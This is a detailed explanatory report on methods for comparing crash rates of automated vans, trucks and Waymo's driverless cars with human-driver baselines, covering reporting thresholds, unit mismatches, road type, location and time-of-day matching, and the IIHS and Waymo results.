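This rate and the national rate of 1.19 count deaths differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that trucks are a third more dangerous than average. Suppose cars and trucks each drive 50 million miles on some road, and one person dies in a crash between a car and a truck. The road's overall rate is 1 death per 100 million miles. The rate of deaths in crashes involving trucks is 2, and the rate for cars is also 2, because the same death is counted in both. A developer of driverless trucks should likewise count every death in a crash involving one of its trucks, whoever caused it, and compare the result with 1.6, because comparing it with 1.19 would be unfair to the developer.

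The 1.6 figure, by contrast, is too broad, since it includes dump trucks, refuse trucks and those heavy pickups. Estimating the risk of a freight route on an interstate requires a figure for tractor-trailers on interstates.

Some of these deaths could be prevented without replacing the human driver. Kidd says that side guards on trailers, which stop a car from sliding underneath, could save over 300 lives a year, but few trailers have them. Driverless tractors pull the same trailers, so the guards would help with automated delivery too.

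### Light vans

The best evidence on vans is Cox and Cicchino's *The maximum potential benefits of safety systems on light van crashes* (2024), which used federal crash data from 2016 to 2021 for vans rated below 10,000 pounds, such as the Ford Transit, Ram ProMaster and Mercedes Sprinter. In an average year, these vans were in 155,895 police-reported crashes, of which 16,352 injured someone and 606 killed someone, according to IIHS's *Explosion of e-commerce calls for safety features that deliver* (2024). That is equivalent to about 2.5% of all police-reported crashes and 1.7% of fatal crashes nationally in 2024.

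The researchers then sorted the crashes by which of four safety systems might have prevented them or made them milder. The following are upper limits on what each system could do.

| System | All van crashes | Fatal van crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front crash prevention (warns or brakes for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists) | 17% | 19% |
| Lane departure prevention | 2% | 11% |
| Blind spot detection | 4% | Few |
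| Intelligent speed assistance (warns a speeding driver or limits the engine) | 4% | 10% |
| All four | 26% | 36% |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every van has the systems and that the systems never fail. The figure for speed assistance may still be too low, because it covers only crashes in which police identified the van as speeding. The study left out systems that detect distracted drivers because police reports miss most distraction.

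Evidence from passenger cars gives a more realistic figure for one of the systems, automatic emergency braking. It halves rear-end crashes in cars, and the same effect in vans would prevent about 12,800 crashes a year. A version that detects pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27%, which would prevent about 200 crashes a year in vans. Together, these reductions would prevent 8% of light-van crashes. An automated van that crashed at 0.8 times the present rate would crash at about 0.87 times the rate of human-driven vans with automatic braking.

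Delivery vans with automatic braking are becoming normal. In December 2026 IIHS announced that carmakers had met a voluntary pledge to fit it to vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, a range that includes many delivery vans. A federal rule adopted in 2024 set a deadline of September 2029 for nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, as AASHTO Journal's *IIHS* reported at the time. Crash data from 2016 to 2021 come from an older fleet, so comparisons that use them will make automated vans look better than they should.

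People outside the van bear much of the harm. Among the crashes the four systems might have addressed, 62% of those with injuries hurt someone outside the van, and 56% of the fatal ones killed someone outside it. In the other 44% of the fatal crashes, only people in the van died. Removing the driver could therefore matter much more for vans than for heavy trucks, although the study's percentages are of crashes and the truck figures are of people.

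Streetsblog USA reports that pedestrians were involved in 1% of light-van crashes but 12% of the deaths. A van's tall front end tends to strike a person in the chest or head and push them under the wheels. If a fleet hit twice as many pedestrians as human drivers do and was otherwise identical, its total crash rate would be only about 1% higher than theirs, but it would cause about 12% more deaths.

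The van study lacks the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and no official US series gives the miles driven by light vans, so the total has to be guessed. Sales are about 500,000 a year. If a van lasts 10 to 15 years, there are between 5 and 7.5 million on the road, and if each covers 12,000 to 20,000 miles a year, together they drive between 60 and 150 billion miles. The crash rate would then be between 1.0 and 2.6 per million miles. An automated fleet with a rate of 1.5 could therefore have a crash rate 50% higher than that of human van drivers or 40% lower.

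### A sixfold error

The first reports of the van study, in spring 2024, gave much higher figures. AASHTO Journal, which covers US state transport departments, put the yearly average at 935,371 crashes and the number that automatic braking could prevent at 77,000. Valdes-Dapena's CNN article, *Insurance group calls for Amazon, FedEx and others to use more safety*, gave the same figures, rounded. The institute's own page now gives the lower figures without explaining the change, but the arithmetic makes the reason almost certain.

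| Yearly figure for light vans | Reports in 2024 | IIHS now | IIHS now × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 935,371 | 155,895 | 935,370 |
| Injury crashes | 98,110 | 16,352 | 98,112 |
| Fatal crashes | 3,637 | 606 | 3,636 |
| Crashes that automatic braking could prevent | 77,000 | 12,800 | 76,800 |
| Pedestrian crashes that it could prevent | 1,200 | 200 | 1,200 |

The study covered six years, and someone apparently mistook the six-year totals for yearly averages. That would inflate every row by the same factor, which a mistake in classifying vehicles, such as counting minivans, would be unlikely to do. The percentages barely changed because the error multiplied both the numerator and the denominator of each fraction.

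Checking the data by vehicle class could still have revealed the mistake. NHTSA reports that 221 van drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were over the alcohol limit, or 12% of all van drivers in fatal crashes that year. That implies a total of about 1,800, including minivan drivers. Cargo vans alone can't have been in 3,637 fatal crashes a year when vans of every kind were in about half that number.

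An error this large would outweigh any real difference between human-driven and automated vans. Suppose an automated van crashes 50% more often than a human-driven one, a rate ratio of 1.5. If the human baseline is six times too high, the ratio comes out at 0.25, and the automated van appears 75% safer.

Classification does seem to explain a smaller mismatch. Subtracting NHTSA's 5,478 large-truck deaths in 2023 from Kidd's 6,535 leaves 1,057 deaths in crashes that involved a light van and no large truck. At the usual ratio of deaths to fatal crashes, the van study's 606 fatal crashes a year would mean only about 650 deaths. There are more vans now than in 2016–2021, and people drive them more, but that growth probably doesn't account for all of a 60% rise. The two counts probably define "light van" differently, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of a trend.

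Streetsblog USA's account also confuses injuries with injury crashes, a common mistake in this field. It says that 98,110 people were injured each year, but that was the (inflated) number of crashes with injuries. Nationally, an injury crash hurts 1.4 people on average.

### Drivers and couriers

In 2022, US truck drivers and driver/sales workers, a group that includes many delivery drivers, died on the job at a rate of about 30 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.7 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The drivers' rate includes deaths from falls and assaults as well as crashes, but not the deaths of people the drivers hit.

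The death rate is also per worker, so it can't be used in a rate ratio with a rate per mile. Thirty deaths per 100,000 workers is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles if each worker drives 25,000 miles a year, as a van driver might, but 0.3 if each drives 100,000 miles, as a long-haul driver might.

Van drivers also have less protection than they could. Drivers who stop every few minutes may not bother to wear a seat belt, even where company policy requires it. When IIHS (2026) checked nine cargo vans and heavy pickups, five lacked an effective belt reminder, including the Ford Transit, the Mercedes Sprinter and Rivian's delivery van. Better reminders would reduce driver injuries without changing the crash rate, leaving fewer injuries for automation to prevent.

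National data barely distinguish couriers on two wheels from other riders. US crashes killed 6,228 motorcyclists and 1,103 cyclists in 2024, but those totals don't show how many were working. In 2022 NHTSA moved riders of motorised bicycles from the motorcyclist count to the cyclist count, so neither count is comparable with earlier years. It also stopped recording crashes that involve only motorised bicycles, so a courier who skids on one and dies is no longer counted.

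Cities that license or regulate delivery apps can measure the harm better. New York's consumer and worker protection department estimated in 2022 that restaurant couriers who worked without a car died at a rate of about 36 per 100,000 a year, around five times the rate for the city's construction workers. Many couriers work part-time, so their risk per hour on the road is higher than that comparison suggests. The estimate is based on a few dozen deaths at most, so one bad year could shift it noticeably.

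### Pay and deadlines

Many people suspect that delivery drivers crash because they are rushing. Streetsblog USA lists the usual complaints about promises of very fast shipping, insecure contract work, and agreements that make contractors bear the legal costs of a crash. Cox would not say whether these contribute to van crashes, which is reasonable because her data did not even include the purpose of the trip.

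Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London interviewed and surveyed British gig-economy drivers and riders, many of whom described speeding or jumping red lights to save time. These accounts can show that the pressure exists, but they can't measure its effect on the crash rate. In the United States, the trucking company J.B. Hunt raised its drivers' pay by more than a third in 1997, and crashes fell by about half, according to research by the labour economist Michael Belzer and his colleagues. The company also began hiring more experienced drivers at the same time, so the drop combines the effect of better pay on a given driver with the effect of attracting better drivers. Bystanders benefit from fewer crashes in either case.

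Employers can also monitor their drivers more closely. Amazon told Valdes-Dapena that collision rates in its branded vans had fallen nearly 40% since it installed equipment that detects speeding, distraction and unfastened belts. The company gave no crash counts or mileage, and newer vans or easier routes may have contributed. If monitoring produced even half of the reported reduction, a monitored human fleet is a much stricter baseline than an unmonitored one, and a retailer could start monitoring its drivers next month.

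It is therefore risky to treat the danger of human delivery as a fixed property of human drivers. If a company pays drivers per delivery and sets impossible schedules, they could have a poor safety record, which would make automated vans look impressive by comparison. The company could have achieved some of that improvement by changing the schedule.

### Candidate baselines

An operator's own crash and mileage records are likely to be a better guide to its fleet's risk than any national figure, because they cover the same vehicles doing the same work. Kidd says that IIHS's sister organisation has begun to collect insurance losses for commercial vehicles, which may eventually provide similar data across many companies. Until then, the public figures below are the main choices for the United States, and all of them need adjusting for place and road type.

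| Vehicle or group | Numerator | Denominator | Year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 39,254 deaths | 3,294 billion vehicle miles (1.19 per 100 million) | 2024 | Includes drunk and leisure driving |
| All traffic, newer estimate | 36,640 deaths | Vehicle miles (1.10 per 100 million) | 2025 | A projection, with the same mix of drivers |
| Large trucks | 5,340 deaths in crashes involving one | About 330 billion truck miles (about 1.6 per 100 million) | 2024 | Mixes tractor-trailers with dump trucks and heavy pickups |
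| Light vans | 155,895 crashes a year, 606 of them fatal | No official mileage | 2016–2021 average | Covers every use of a van, and an older fleet |
| Trucks and light vans together | 6,535 deaths | No matching mileage | 2023 | Too broad for any one kind of delivery |
| Couriers' own cars | No separate count | None | – | Hidden among private cars |
| Couriers on mopeds or motorcycles | No separate count, within 6,228 motorcyclist deaths | None | 2024 | Most of the dead were not working |
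| Bicycle and other car-free couriers, New York | Courier deaths (about 36 per 100,000 workers) | Workers | 2022 estimate | Few deaths, one city, no mileage |
| Truck and delivery drivers at work | Deaths on the job (about 30 per 100,000) | Full-time workers | 2022 | Leaves out the public and includes deaths other than crashes |

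## Making the two crash rates comparable

A company running an automated fleet has to report minor contacts that many human drivers would not report, while a police database includes only the crashes that someone tells the police about. Automated and human-driven vehicles also run on different roads and at different hours. A ratio of the two crash rates that ignores these differences can be wrong by a factor of five, even if it uses the right human drivers as its baseline.

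*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known guide to the corrections. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist's fifteen recommendations grew out of a meeting of researchers from developers, insurers and universities in Washington in January 2024. It requires a study to match the units of the two rates and to deal with differences in reporting, and it recommends allowing for where and when each group drives. It advises that any remaining bias should work against the automated vehicles, so that readers can treat the measured benefit as a minimum.

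Two researchers who helped write the checklist work for IIHS, the insurers' research institute, and in July 2026 they published a study that follows most of these steps. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars carry passengers rather than parcels, but Waymo was the only company whose published mileage allowed the comparison. A delivery fleet's record would need to be analyzed the same way.

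### Deaths, crashes or crashed vehicles

The human crash rate has to be based on crashed vehicles rather than crashes. According to the checklist, counting vehicles makes the national human rate 1.8 times as high. A researcher who counts crashes instead turns a true automated-to-human ratio of 0.32 into about 0.58, which makes the automated fleet look worse than it is.

This mistake is common. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists six studies from 2015 to 2024 whose human rates had the wrong unit. A similar problem occurs when the human rate counts deaths and the automated rate counts vehicles. This usually makes the automated fleet look worse too, although a crash that kills several people in one car makes it look better.

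Teoh and colleagues counted drivers, so each two-vehicle crash should count twice in their human data. Consistent with this, 96,452 drivers in two-vehicle crashes ran into the back of another vehicle, and the same number were hit from behind.

Some companies publish miles per crash, the inverse of crashes per mile, which is easier to misread. A fleet that drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, has 25% fewer crashes per mile. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles per crash, compared with 250,000 for human drivers, has 50% fewer. The checklist recommends crashes per mile because the same gap of 250,000 miles per crash can represent such different reductions.

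### The reporting threshold

Comparing all crashes reported under the Standing General Order (SGO) with police-reported crashes makes the automated fleet look far worse than it is, because the SGO data include many minor incidents that a human driver would not normally have to report. Under the SGO, a company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025, almost any contact qualified. In one reported case, a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. A human driver normally has to report a crash only if the damage exceeds a set amount, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. The checklist cites an earlier analysis of Waymo's cars in which 48% of the crashes changed the car's speed by less than an estimated 1 mph.

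The reporting rules then changed in the summer of 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its automated one, if the damage is less than $1,000 and there is no other serious consequence. A fleet's count could therefore have dropped without any change in how its vehicles drove, and a plot of SGO reports across that date will show an improvement that is partly an effect of the new rules.

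Teoh and colleagues used reports from July 2021 to December 2024, all under the old rules. They started with 1,692 records, many of them duplicates. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and Waymo and the contractor that managed its test drivers both reported Waymo's. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes (a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, for instance) or happened while a person was driving. They also dropped two that were described in too little detail to judge, which left 736.

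Three reviewers read the company's account of each of the 736 incidents and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They aimed to ignore the expensive sensors and the company's name on the door. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 incidents reportable, 79 "maybe" and 577 not reportable. They included the maybes, following the checklist's advice to err against the automated vehicles, which gave 159 possibly police-reportable crashes, or 22% of the total.

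Counting every crash that led to a tow would be simpler and take less reading, but it would make automated vehicles look worse. Fleets tow them for reasons that have little to do with the force of the crash, such as a sensor knocked out of line. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 SGO crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Automated vehicles are usually standing still when someone hits them, so damage alone can't explain the difference.

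### Crashes that people never report

People often don't call the police even when a crash is above the legal reporting threshold. The checklist and the IIHS study both cite a US government estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries go unreported. Scanlon and McMurry's group also describe a San Francisco comparison of police and hospital records in which, among people with severe injuries, 39% of vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians did not appear in police reports.

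Crashes missing from the human record make human drivers look safer than they are, and automated vehicles worse by comparison. One remedy is to scale up the human count. If 32% of injury crashes are missing, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47% more. If 60% of damage-only crashes are missing, the reported number has to be multiplied by 2.5, so the result depends heavily on whether 60% is right for the city in question. Another remedy is to remove from the automated record the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Researchers can also restrict both records to crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag, but then they have far fewer crashes to count.

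California's state crash database doesn't have to include damage-only crashes, and some police forces send in only part of theirs or none. Scanlon and McMurry's group therefore advise against judging automated vehicles by police-reported crashes of all kinds, and prefer to count crashes that involve injuries, airbag deployments or deaths. The main IIHS result uses the measure they advise against, and this probably matters in San Francisco.

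### Road type

Freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians, and people crash less per mile on them. In the five urban areas that Scanlon and McMurry's group studied, the rate of injury crashes on ordinary streets was 1.7 to 2.8 times the rate on freeways. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) gives a ratio of 2.3 for fatal crashes across the 50 largest US urban areas.

The average human crash rate for all roads is too low a benchmark for a driverless van on city streets, which makes the van look worse than it should, and too high for a driverless truck on an interstate, which makes the truck look better. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles on streets and 2 times on freeways, and drive half their miles on each, so that their overall rate is 3. A driverless truck that stays on the freeway and crashes 2.4 times per million miles has a rate 20% below the overall human rate but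 20% above the human rate on freeways.

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. About 22% of the human crashes had happened on freeways.

### District and hour

Location affects the comparison both between cities and within them. According to Waymo, drivers on Memphis's surface streets are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers on Boston's, and a national average is wrong by a factor of about three in each city. Within a city, a fleet working in the centre meets more traffic than the average driver does.

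Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe a way to allow for this. They divide a county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, work out the human crash rate in each, and average those rates according to where the automated fleet drives:

matched human rate = sum of (automated miles in cell × human rate in cell) ÷ all automated miles

If human drivers in a city with two districts crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their overall rate is 2.8. If a delivery fleet drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the matched human rate is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the fleet crashes 3 times per million miles, the ratio of its rate to the human rate is 1.07 before matching and 0.63 after.

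Using data from 21.9 million miles of Waymo's driving, Chen and colleagues found that matching by district raised the human crash rate by 10–47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12–20% in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. All five researchers work for Waymo, and the adjustment mostly helps their employer, but the same formula would count against a company that drove only in quiet suburbs. Waymo's early driving in San Francisco was also in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, according to Scanlon and colleagues, but the matched human rate rose to more than 30% above that average after the commercial launch. The human rate therefore needs to be recalculated each time a fleet expands.

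Time of day can matter even more. People do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., but according to Waymo their crash rate in those hours is 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times at weekends. Waymo's cars do four times that share of their driving overnight. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimate that people who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers overall.

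Parcel vans mostly work by day, so a human crash rate averaged over all hours is slightly too high for them and makes an automated van look safer by comparison. If the hours after midnight are four times as dangerous, leaving them out lowers the human rate by about 5%. For trucks that run through the night, the adjustment is much larger and harder to interpret. Roads at 3 a.m. are dangerous partly because they are dark and partly because some drivers are drunk, and a human rate matched by hour includes both risks. A driverless truck that replaces a sober professional at that hour should get credit for coping with the dark but not for being sober, because the driver it replaces was sober too.

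Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for location or darkness. Their human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Both omissions probably made Waymo look somewhat worse.

### Vehicle type

Correcting for vehicle type makes little difference for driverless cars. Scanlon and McMurry's group report that including trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles lowers the human crash rate by about 5% compared with passenger vehicles alone. Teoh and colleagues included the other vehicles because passenger vehicles drive over 90% of urban miles, which again makes the comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo.

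For delivery, the difference can be large. Based on the 5%, heavy trucks, which drive most of the other miles, appear to have fewer crashes per mile than cars do. If a developer compared its driverless trucks with cars, their rate for crashes of all kinds would look better than it should. Vans have no official mileage figures, so a matched rate for them has to come from an operator's own records.

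### Supervised and driverless miles

Adding supervised miles to the denominator makes a driverless fleet look safer, because the supervisor prevents some crashes. The fleet looks more dangerous if supervised crashes are counted without their miles, which is easy to do by accident because the SGO files mix supervised and driverless crashes. Of the 159 possibly reportable crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, but the car was driverless in only 64 of those. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, and dividing all 89 crashes by those miles would have raised the rate ratio from 0.32 to 0.44.

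Separating driverless crashes from the rest requires knowing how each company reports the operator. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects "None" for the years 2021 to 2024 gets 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Including the remote category adds Cruise's incidents, but a remote operator may have been steering.

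Teoh and colleagues counted the system as driving when a supervisor grabbed the wheel just before impact. This seems right, since the system had driven the car into the situation.

### A period fixed in advance

The IIHS study's yearly figures for Waymo show how much the choice of dates can matter.

| Year | Driverless miles (millions) | Possibly reportable crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
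|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.42 |
| 2022 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 3.81 |
| 2023 | 9.12 | 16 | 1.75 | 4.09 |
| 2024 | 39.99 | 47 | 1.18 | 4.02 |

Choosing the reporting period after seeing the data can skew the result in either direction. At the end of 2022, a company could have announced that its cars had gone a whole year without a reportable crash, while a critic could have pointed to 2021, when a single crash made the rate more than twice the later average. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers fix the reporting period before any analysis. They also want companies to publish the human benchmark early, ideally before the fleet has driven any miles, so that outsiders can object to it before anyone knows whom it favours.

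No single period is best for every purpose. A crash rate over all miles since launch uses the most data but is slow to show a change in safety. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record installs new software that doubles its crash rate. After 2 million miles, the all-time rate has risen only from 1.28 to 1.33, too small a change to notice. A rate over only the latest few million miles would show the change sooner but vary more by chance. The human crash data also limit the period, because states often publish their records a year or more late. Teoh and colleagues' comparison stopped at the end of 2024.

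### The IIHS result

After these steps, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

64 ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

901,525 ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The interval doesn't account for errors in matching the two records. For crashes that injured someone, the ratio was 0.19, but about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants who could be injured.

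Using the raw reports would have produced a very different result. The table shows successive counts from the same study, each divided by the same 50 million miles, and compares the resulting rates with the human rate of 4.06.

| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per million miles | Apparent rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SGO records, every company | 1,692 | 33.9 | 8.3 |
| Separate incidents, every company | 977 | 19.6 | 4.8 |
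| Usable incidents, every company | 736 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
| Usable Waymo incidents | 488 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Usable Waymo incidents, driverless only | 372 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Driverless and possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

The top rows divide every company's crashes by one company's miles, a mistake few people would make knowingly. The mistake in the fifth row is easier to make. That row uses the right company and the right miles and has no duplicates, yet it makes Waymo's cars look 83% more dangerous than human drivers. It differs from the row below only in its reporting threshold.

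The cities differed a good deal.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Rate ratio | Rate ratio, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 | 0 (no injury crashes) |

Austin's figure rests on two crashes and means very little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the injury figures support that. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes on record in San Francisco, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The true shares are unlikely to differ that much, so San Francisco's police are probably recording fewer of the crashes without injuries. Arizona's lower damage threshold also adds to the contrast. In injury crashes alone,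 Waymo's advantage is about the same in all three larger cities, although the counts are only 7, 5 and 2.

The overall human rate also weights each city by its share of human driving, and Los Angeles accounts for a far larger share of human miles than of Waymo's. Applying Chen's formula to the four cities lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84. At that rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, so the ratio becomes 0.33. Pooling the cities made almost no difference here, but it could matter a great deal for a fleet that worked mainly in one low-crash town.

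The study shows no clear benefit for cyclists. Waymo's cars had 3 possibly reportable crashes with cyclists, and human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance. The ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be less than half the human one or more than three times as high. The cars had one crash with a pedestrian, which gives a ratio of 0.24, but the interval for that ratio also includes 1. A delivery company sending vans down residential streets can't rely on the 0.32 ratio for cyclists and pedestrians, the people its vans are most likely to hurt there.

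### Weak points in the IIHS study

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the accounts come from the companies, often with parts blacked out. Still, only a large error by the researchers would reverse the result. Waymo's rate would equal the human one at 203 crashes, which would require 139 of the 308 driverless incidents they rejected, or 45%, to be reportable. Counting only the definite cases leaves 25 crashes and puts Waymo's rate at 0.12 times the human one.

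Two checks show how much the ratio depends on the researchers' reading of the incidents. The SGO files record some police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, and the police had filed a report every time, the ratio would rise to about 0.56. That is a harsh assumption, because the files record no police involvement in about a third of the incidents judged reportable. For the second check, Jang had a language model apply a written rule to the accounts of a similar set of incidents. The model classed 26.8% as possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. An increase of that size would bring the ratio to about 0.39.

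The researchers couldn't adjust for speed limits, because nobody publishes miles by speed limit for either group. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with a fifth of the human crashes. The limit is unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Crashes on slower roads should be milder, which would lower Waymo's injury figures in particular. But many slow streets are also crowded, and Chen and colleagues found that Waymo does a larger share of its driving than people do in the parts of San Francisco and Phoenix where people crash most. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

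The human mileage data also has problems. Phoenix's official mileage fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion miles between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate rose by 22%. San Francisco's mileage rose by more than a quarter over the same period. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting, and say basic checks did not alter their conclusions.

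This comparison covers only Waymo. Cruise had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes in the same period, but the researchers couldn't calculate a rate because they had no comparable mileage. Cruise's rate can't be assumed to be close to Waymo's, and there is even less reason to apply the 0.32 figure to a delivery van or truck with different software. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with supervised driving kept separate. They also say that reading every account by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

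### Comparing crashes without miles

Jang tries to avoid the need for mileage data by studying what kinds of crash automated vehicles have rather than how often they crash. This requires only the crash reports. The language model sorted 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 into the crash types that the US government uses. Jang then compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024, mainly the driverless ones, with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. To reduce the threshold problem, Jang accepts a difference only if it holds under several definitions of a reportable crash.

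Two differences passed. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, so the true share is probably even lower. The model's coding of turns across a path cannot be checked directly with the files.

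An automated fleet can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers but a higher rate per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in 25 million miles, 20 of them with no other vehicle, and an automated fleet has 100 crashes in 5 million miles, 10 of them with no other vehicle. The fleet's share of single-vehicle crashes is half as large, but its rate is 2 per million miles, compared with 0.8 for human drivers. Jang says the method can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often. The IIHS study can show this for Waymo, and it found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

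Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into someone else about 12 times for every 100 times someone ran into them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. If being hit from behind depends only on how far a vehicle drives, the number of those hits can be used in place of the missing mileage, a method known as quasi-induced exposure. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this method suits automated vehicles, because the system controls all of the driving and may change how often others hit it. For example, a vehicle that brakes abruptly would be hit from behind more often and so seem better at avoiding other cars than it is.

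The IIHS figures allow a rough test of the method. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in 2 two-vehicle crashes and were rear-ended in 13, a ratio of 0.15, which implies an 85% reduction in rear-ending others. The reduction measured with actual miles was 91%. The method slightly underestimated the reduction because Waymo's cars also seem to get hit less often than human drivers do, although that difference could be chance. Two crashes are too few for a strong test, and both studies depend on reports that the companies wrote. Jang's model recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, apparently because it relied on the companies' wording, so the final estimate uses the recorded damage instead.

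Even when a delivery company publishes no mileage, this kind of analysis can help engineers find possible problems. If an unusually large share of a van's crashes happen while it is reversing, the company should find out why. But a regulator deciding whether to allow more of those vans would need to know how far they had driven.

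## What company data and insurance claims show for driverless cars

Nearly all the driverless mileage that outsiders can use to calculate a crash rate comes from taxis, and most of it comes from one company. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars carry people, so their record may not apply to vans and trucks.

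### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and weights the human crash rates to reflect the districts where its cars drive. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

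Waymo publishes each percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the crash counts. For example, it reports an 82.12% reduction in injury crashes, or 841 fewer, so human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance and Waymo's cars had about 183. The intervals in the table allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as known, which is reasonable because people drive billions of miles a year in these cities.

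| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

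Nine cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65, is a clear difference. The IIHS study had too few cyclist crashes to show one.

The count of serious crashes is the least certain. Waymo takes each crash's severity from police reports it gets through public records requests, and marks the severity as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

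The figure for all injuries depends on scaling up the human count to include the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported. Without that adjustment, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes and the reduction would be 74%. This unadjusted comparison probably understates the reduction, since Waymo's 183 crashes probably include some that nobody reported to the police, but it shows roughly how much the figure depends on one national estimate. Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ from city to city. The airbag and serious-injury figures are not adjusted for underreporting.

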